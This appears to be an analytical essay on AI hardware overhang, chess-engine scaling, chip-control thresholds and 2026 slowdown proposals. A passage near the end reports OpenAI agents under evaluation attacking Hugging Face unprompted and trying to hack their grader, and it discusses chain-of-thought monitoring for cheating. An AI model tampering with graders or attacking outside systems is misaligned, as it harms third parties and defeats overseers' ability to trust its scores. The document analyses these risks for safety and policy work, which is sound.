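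Neural networks also lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish did, and some would not run on very old ones. If human-level AI needs a lot of memory or a special kind of chip, many existing computers will add nothing to the overhang.

At Christiano's suggestion, Hippke also gave Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the 1990s, about 200 times its original compute (*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, 2021). It still lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the other 18. The extra compute had raised its rating by about 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a new one. This supports step 3, because programmers needed better software to get most of the benefit of the new machines.

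Even so, chess programs never made the sudden leap that an overhang is supposed to allow. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable, in 2008, equalled four years. A commenter on Christiano's post said chess programs had improved slowly, through many small tricks, but warned against generalising from them because a single paper has sometimes made other problems far easier to solve.

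Chess therefore shows a third way a takeoff could be late but smooth. If the missing knowledge consists of many pieces, each useful by itself, programmers use up the overhang gradually as they find the pieces. DeepMind's "evolutions" of LLMs could work like this. Programmers could not use up the overhang gradually if the missing knowledge were a single idea that is useless until it is complete.

### What the spare power buys

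*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, similarly noted that chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

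But a linear improvement can still be decisive. Hippke estimated that doubling a chess program's compute usually added about 70 Elo points at the speeds common in 2021. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would add 700 points, which would give an expected score of 98% against the original program. The true gain would be smaller, because each doubling helps less than the one before. For weather forecasts, the same increase in compute might bring only a modest improvement. Copying an AI avoids these diminishing returns when the work consists of many separate jobs, since a thousand copies can handle a thousand legal cases at once.

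### Sudden jumps in other technologies

History gives some idea of how often progress is abrupt. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. Grace's team measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention added 50, the jump was worth about 25 years. They found ten events clearly worth more than a century, and another five worth between ten and a hundred years.

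One of the largest jumps was in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. According to *Historic trends in technological progress*, the gain from the first telegraph cable, in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting connection was not made until 1866. A new method can break records immediately and still need years of work before people can rely on it.

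There were fifteen jumps in 37 trends, some of them centuries long, so a jump is unlikely in any particular year. Grace was also looking for jumps, so they may be even rarer in most technologies. However, people who expect a missing idea predict a jump when a new method replaces the old one, as the telegraph replaced letters carried by ship. The general rate probably understates the chance of a jump in that case.

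Overhangs seem to be uncommon. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases resembling what might happen if a ban on AI progress ended and developers could suddenly use all the hardware improvements made during it, and found none. The nearest example in the discussion of the post was land speed records, which partly caught up, but not for long. This is decent evidence against a great leap after a deliberate pause. It is weaker evidence about a missing idea, because in that case everyone is free to use the hardware but the old method fails to do so.

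### Would one idea be enough?

The first version of a new method may be very inefficient. Suppose it needs 10¹⁸ operations per second to run one mind, a thousand times the middle estimate for a brain. The 200,000 chips could then run only 200 copies. If the method became three times as efficient each year, the rate usually given for language models, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years. At 16-fold a year, the median estimate for developers catching up with a leader, it would take two and a half years. Such a takeoff could still change the world quickly, but people would have time to notice it.

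Companies also now use their data centres to train and run other AI, whereas the 2010 argument assumes that spare computing power is available to whoever finds the idea. A new system would have to displace services that customers already pay for, and older AI might already be doing much of the work the new system could do. This would slow the spread of a system that was only slightly better than existing ones, but it would slow a far better one much less, since its makers could reassign their own chips within days and outbid others for more. Salamon and Bostrom expect copying to continue until another copy would earn less than its computation costs.

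Byrnes, who thinks LLMs lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, expects rapid progress once a new method supplies it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that after the method first does something impressive, developers will need between zero and 30 person-years of work to turn it into superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress with LLMs. He thinks the new method would go from its first impressive results to superintelligence in at most two years, possibly within a single training run. AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen, because most of the gain would come from the original insight.

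Byrnes argues that LLMs became useful early by imitating human text, but that his new kind of AI would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did at board games. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person was hard, and making it superhuman then took little extra work. Byrnes expects the new AI to look unimpressive until its developers have solved nearly all the difficult problems. He adds that a gradual takeoff requires something that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be.

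The need for experience could make the arrival less sudden. An AI that runs a factory or tests medicines cannot practise as quickly as AlphaZero did, because it has to wait for results. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence only has to be able to work things out, not know them already, and he imagines it mastering an unfamiliar subject in a day by reading and trying things on a computer. That may be right for programming or mathematics, but it is less convincing for fields in which nobody has yet done the necessary experiments.

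He also thinks a much stronger AI could get the chips it needs by outbidding or defeating weaker AIs, even if those had filled the world's data centres for five years. That follows if the gap between them is as large as he expects, but the size of that gap is the part of his argument with the least evidence. His figure of zero to 30 person-years is a guess, and the transformer, the best recent example of a new method, took far more work to turn into today's systems.

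### Compute and ideas growing together

The 2010 argument assumes that software is either ready or missing. In 2026, algorithms and hardware improve together, and companies use new chips as soon as they can. If LLMs reach human level through a series of additions, developers will find each one while working close to the limit of their hardware, so decades of unused computing power won't accumulate. Any suddenness would then come mainly from the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it, along with any acceleration from AI research.

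Reasoning models may be a small example of an overhang. OpenAI already had the chips and pretrained models before it developed o3, and a new idea got much more out of them, as o3's sharply higher scores on Chollet's first puzzles showed. The effect on the economy was far less sudden, because o3 still could not do most jobs by itself.

If a big idea is missing, the hardware overhang is growing much faster than Shulman and Sandberg had reason to expect. At recent rates of growth in hardware and spending, a five-year wait multiplies physical compute by about 740, compared with ten if compute doubled every eighteen months. Hardware has probably caught up with the brain already, so even an arrival in 2031 could be late enough for their argument to apply.

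Spending may not keep rising if LLMs stop improving. If it stayed level and only the hardware got better, compute would grow about 7.6-fold in five years. If LLMs keep improving, companies will probably buy many more chips, but a new method will have to compete with much better AI for those chips.

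## What each view implies for control of chips and for safety research

AI chips are among the few things a government can count if it wants to slow AI down, or just to know who is building what. They are physical objects that come from a handful of factories, whereas ideas can't be seen and researchers can move abroad. Most plans for controlling advanced AI therefore start with chips, and these plans work only as long as dangerous systems need a great many chips.

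### How chip controls work

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which special rules apply to a training run. In the mild version, a developer who crosses it must report the run and test the model. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, recommends using the threshold only as a filter to help regulators decide where to look, because compute is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic has proposed rules that would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, and only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

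*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a much stricter version for a world where the major governments have decided to halt AI progress for now. They would ban training above the threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

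The plan concentrates on training because training uses the large clusters. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the biggest open models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone. Governments therefore have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

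Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, they can estimate each chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

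The data centre's operator then has to account for what the chips have been doing. Suppose the centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm the work done in 7 million of those hours. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, up to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of secret computation could fit in the other 200,000 chip-hours. At that monthly rate, a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 14 months, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP would take six weeks.

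Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes, which would take 23 days over a link that carries a megabyte a second. The same link could easily carry the text that a thousand users are reading. However, developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so that scattered clusters can train a model together. Scher and Thiergart list this among the core difficulties, and say that most of the technical methods they describe still need years of development. Until then, physical inspections could often be used instead.

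### How fast a threshold loses its hold

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train on the day governments ban runs above 10²⁵. To finish in 100 days, a cheat would need about 116,000 chips running at full speed, which would be hard to hide. If better algorithms then divide the compute required by r each year, it falls to an amount T after

t = ln(10²⁷/T) / ln r

years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60.

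| Compute that is enough to train the system | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year | Years at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the legal limit | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight AI chips for a year | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one gaming card for a year | 11.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to divide it by r every year. The ban would soon cover university clusters, and eventually home computers.

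The table probably exaggerates the danger from small machines. Chips seldom run at full speed, and a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model. The 60-fold rate would probably fall if nobody could train a better model for followers to learn from. If the largest gains appear mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, small runs will benefit less than the average rate implies.

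All three columns assume smooth progress, but a missing idea might arrive suddenly. A training method as efficient as the brain might need only about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation a person's brain does in its first 32 years. That is below the 10²⁵ limit, so the training run would be legal as soon as someone found the method, and a hundred chips could finish it in under four months.

Controlling who runs the result might be even harder. Byrnes thinks one gaming card could run a human-level mind. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he notes that people had apparently bought 130,000 of the card he has in mind by early 2023, mostly for home computers. He thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could then control the technology. Thresholds would still help for a while if the first version of the new method were inefficient and needed a big cluster, as Greenblatt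 expects.

Barnett accepts that restraint lasting more than a few months would require limits on research as well as on chips. Governments could track and regularly interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the leading models. This is at least imaginable if progress comes from LLM research, but if the missing idea could come from a neuroscientist or a mathematician, governments would not know whom to interview.

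If human-level AI needs a different kind of machine, governments that monitor graphics chips will be monitoring the wrong hardware. Control might still be easier, because at first the new machines would probably come from one or two makers. Laws would have to define the controlled hardware broadly, since rules written for digital AI chips might not cover analog devices. If human-level AI came through brain emulation, the scanners would be the obvious thing to control.

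### Keeping chips from a rival

Export controls try to slow a rival country by denying it advanced chips and the equipment to make them. They fit the compute view best. Amodei also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, because a company that can rent chips abroad has less need to import them.

Chips account for only part of the gap between American and Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. Chinese laboratories can, for example, train on the output of American models or adopt techniques that American laboratories have already proved.

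Barnett's earlier study of 36 innovations suggests that export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' algorithmic progress, because the rivals already have enough hardware for most of the experiments. If human-level AI requires a missing idea, export controls will therefore do little to stop a rival from finding it. They would still limit how many copies of the resulting AI that rival could run, which could matter a great deal in the first year.

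### Pauses and stored-up hardware

Some people object to pausing AI because companies would accumulate better chips in the meantime and then make years of progress at once. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years while physical compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year. When the ban ends, a company could train with 14 times as much compute as before the ban. Two years of progress would then reach the public in a few months, leaving people less time to adapt.

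Without the ban, however, the company would have had the same 14-fold increase by the same date, and two more years of experience with large models. So the objection shows that a pause might make progress less smooth, but not that it would bring human-level AI sooner. Uneven progress would still be harmful if institutions adapt better to gradual change.

Governments could also include chips in the pause. If companies could only replace old chips with better ones, and performance per dollar rose 1.5-fold each year, the increase over two years would be 2.25-fold instead of 14-fold. If chip production stopped, there would be no increase. Barnett thinks governments would find new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. But stopping production would also deprive people who use chips for harmless purposes, so it would be much harder to agree on than a ban on the largest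 training runs.

Another reply, that ideas slow down when experiments stop, is less convincing because researchers could have made about half of the innovations in Barnett's study with eight chips. Barnett also suggests that scarce compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that people would keep making models cheaper to run even during a full pause.

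A pause in large training runs would delay human-level AI most if compute is the bottleneck. If an idea is missing, much of the search for it would continue, and the pause might even move talented people into that search while unused chips accumulated. The overhang objection is therefore strongest for people who think an idea is missing. Byrnes is an exception because he thinks the world already has so much suitable hardware that a few more years of chips would make little difference.

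### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

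Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law to slow development. Companies would have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. As of early December, all of these were proposals or voluntary steps.

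In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such measures would gain. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the postponement, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. The model recently failed to predict a large acceleration, so its estimates should be treated with caution, but the difference between the two measures is plausible if progress depends more on continuous research than on the date of one big run.

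Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. For a slowdown within one country, his group has suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A compute limit is easier to check, and it applies before anyone has built the dangerous system. An ability limit would still make sense if developers changed their methods, but a regulator can apply it only if good tests exist and the developer submits the system for testing.

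A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, depends much more on one paradigm, text prediction. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he wants laboratories to agree on a limit for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He concedes that better reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A system that learned from video and planned with a world model might not predict text, in which case the limit would not apply to it.

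Many Americans fear that slowing down would give China the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it, since each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a one-time loss of 70% of a company's chips would set it back about six months. This reasoning assumes that both countries are on the same path, but a Chinese laboratory that found a missing idea would not need to follow that path.

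### Which safety research would carry over

Most research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, now uses LLMs. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time to prevent dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for this research. His view is persuasive if human-level AI will develop from these models, but if it will use a different principle, studying them may still teach researchers little about how to make it safe.

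Some safety lessons would carry over to systems that aren't transformers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the program that graded them. One practical lesson is to keep the grader on machines the system cannot reach, and to test that barrier as an intruder would. Any capable system that learns by raising a score might learn to tamper with the score, whether it plans in words or in numbers.

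People or other programs can now check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out, for signs of cheating. AI Futures Project counts keeping this reasoning readable among the safer but more expensive design choices. Reading the chain of thought probably would not work for a planner of the kind LeCun proposes, which would leave no text to read, so researchers would need another way to find out what it was planning.

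Continual learning would make safety testing harder even if the new system were mostly a transformer. If its parameters changed every day as it worked, a test in January would be poor evidence about how it would behave in June. Copies doing different jobs would also diverge, so each would need its own tests.

Whether to prepare for an unknown design depends partly on how much warning there will be. Byrnes expects at most two years between a new method's first impressive results and superintelligence, which is little time to start a field of research. But researchers can't run experiments on a design nobody has invented, and much of what they guess about it will be wrong. LLMs may also be able to do much of the safety research by the time the design appears.

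A rough calculation shows what the choice turns on. Suppose a project on LLMs is worth 1 if LLMs reach human level and 0.2 if another design does. Suppose a project on other designs is worth nothing in the first case and 0.5 in the second, because half of them guess the design wrong. If p is the chance that LLMs get there, the expected values are:

p + 0.2(1 − p) and 0.5(1 − p)

These are equal when p is about 23%, so on these invented numbers the LLM project is better for anyone who gives LLMs a higher chance. But the calculation treats every project as equally useful, and the first few projects in a neglected area are often more useful than another in a crowded one. So it makes sense for most safety researchers to study LLMs and for some to study other designs, starting with those that already exist on a small scale, such as V-JEPA 2 or programs that keep learning while they work.

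### Who gets there, and how much warning others get

If compute is the bottleneck, one of a few companies will probably build the first human-level AI. Outsiders would see the data centres going up years in advance, and test scores would give some idea of progress. The main political worry would be concentration of power, since a few executives could control many thousands of AI workers, all copies of the same system, before any competitor had built a human-level AI.

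Byrnes thinks a startup or university group might find the missing idea and use it to build human-level AI on its own machines, without first adapting it to the world's largest clusters. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI would then see nothing unusual. A large company could still overtake that group once the idea leaked, because it could run far more copies of the AI.

Byrnes disagrees with people who think small groups hardly matter since large companies will always be able to run smarter AI with the same method. Whether an AI can help someone create a pandemic depends on its own abilities, not on whether a better AI exists elsewhere. The owners of the better AI might fail to protect everyone else, or might not try.

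If human-level AI needed a different kind of machine, it would probably be easier to see coming, because somebody would have to build factories for that machine. Brain emulation would need a large scanning project, and animal brains would probably be emulated before human ones. If the last obstacle were the right program for machines already in production, these signs would give much less warning.

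### Is the data-centre boom a mistake?

Spending trillions on data centres could make sense even if scaling will not lead to AGI, although Marcus argues otherwise. Companies already sell LLM services for programming and office work, and that revenue can pay for a data centre. The investment is bad only if the revenue falls short, or if investors paid a price based on AGI arriving on schedule.

Buying chips now to prepare for a missing idea would be a poor plan, however, because the same money will buy far more computing power in five years if chips keep improving. Land, buildings and power connections keep their value longer, and a company could probably reuse much of them even if human-level AI needed a different kind of machine. Barnett also points to a political drawback, because heavy investment made in expectation of further progress makes it harder for governments to stop that progress.

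### Steps that make sense under every view

Governments should find out where the large stocks of AI chips are. If compute is the bottleneck, they can't enforce a threshold without knowing this. If a new idea is needed, the same records would show who could run a million copies of the resulting system the week after the idea is discovered. Barnett recommends building location checks into new chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These steps would help least if Byrnes is right about gaming cards, but they would not interfere with other measures.

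Safety rules also need a trigger that does not depend on company size. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. That is reasonable if dangerous AI takes billions of dollars to build, but it could leave out a ten-person laboratory with a breakthrough. Lawmakers could keep the size limit for routine paperwork and require developers of any size to report a system that shows dangerous abilities in specified tests. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, because employees are likely to notice an unexpected jump in ability before outsiders do.

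Even without knowing which design will succeed, laboratories can isolate their graders, protect their models from theft and practise shutting systems down. The United States and China can agree on how to warn each other about a sudden advance, whatever causes it.

Barnett urges governments to act early because they may pass the point of no return without any visible sign. That is a good argument for reporting rules and chip records, which are fairly cheap and could be dropped by a later government. Halting chip production is much more expensive, and the case for it depends on both the danger being close and the supply of chips being the main limit on AI progress.
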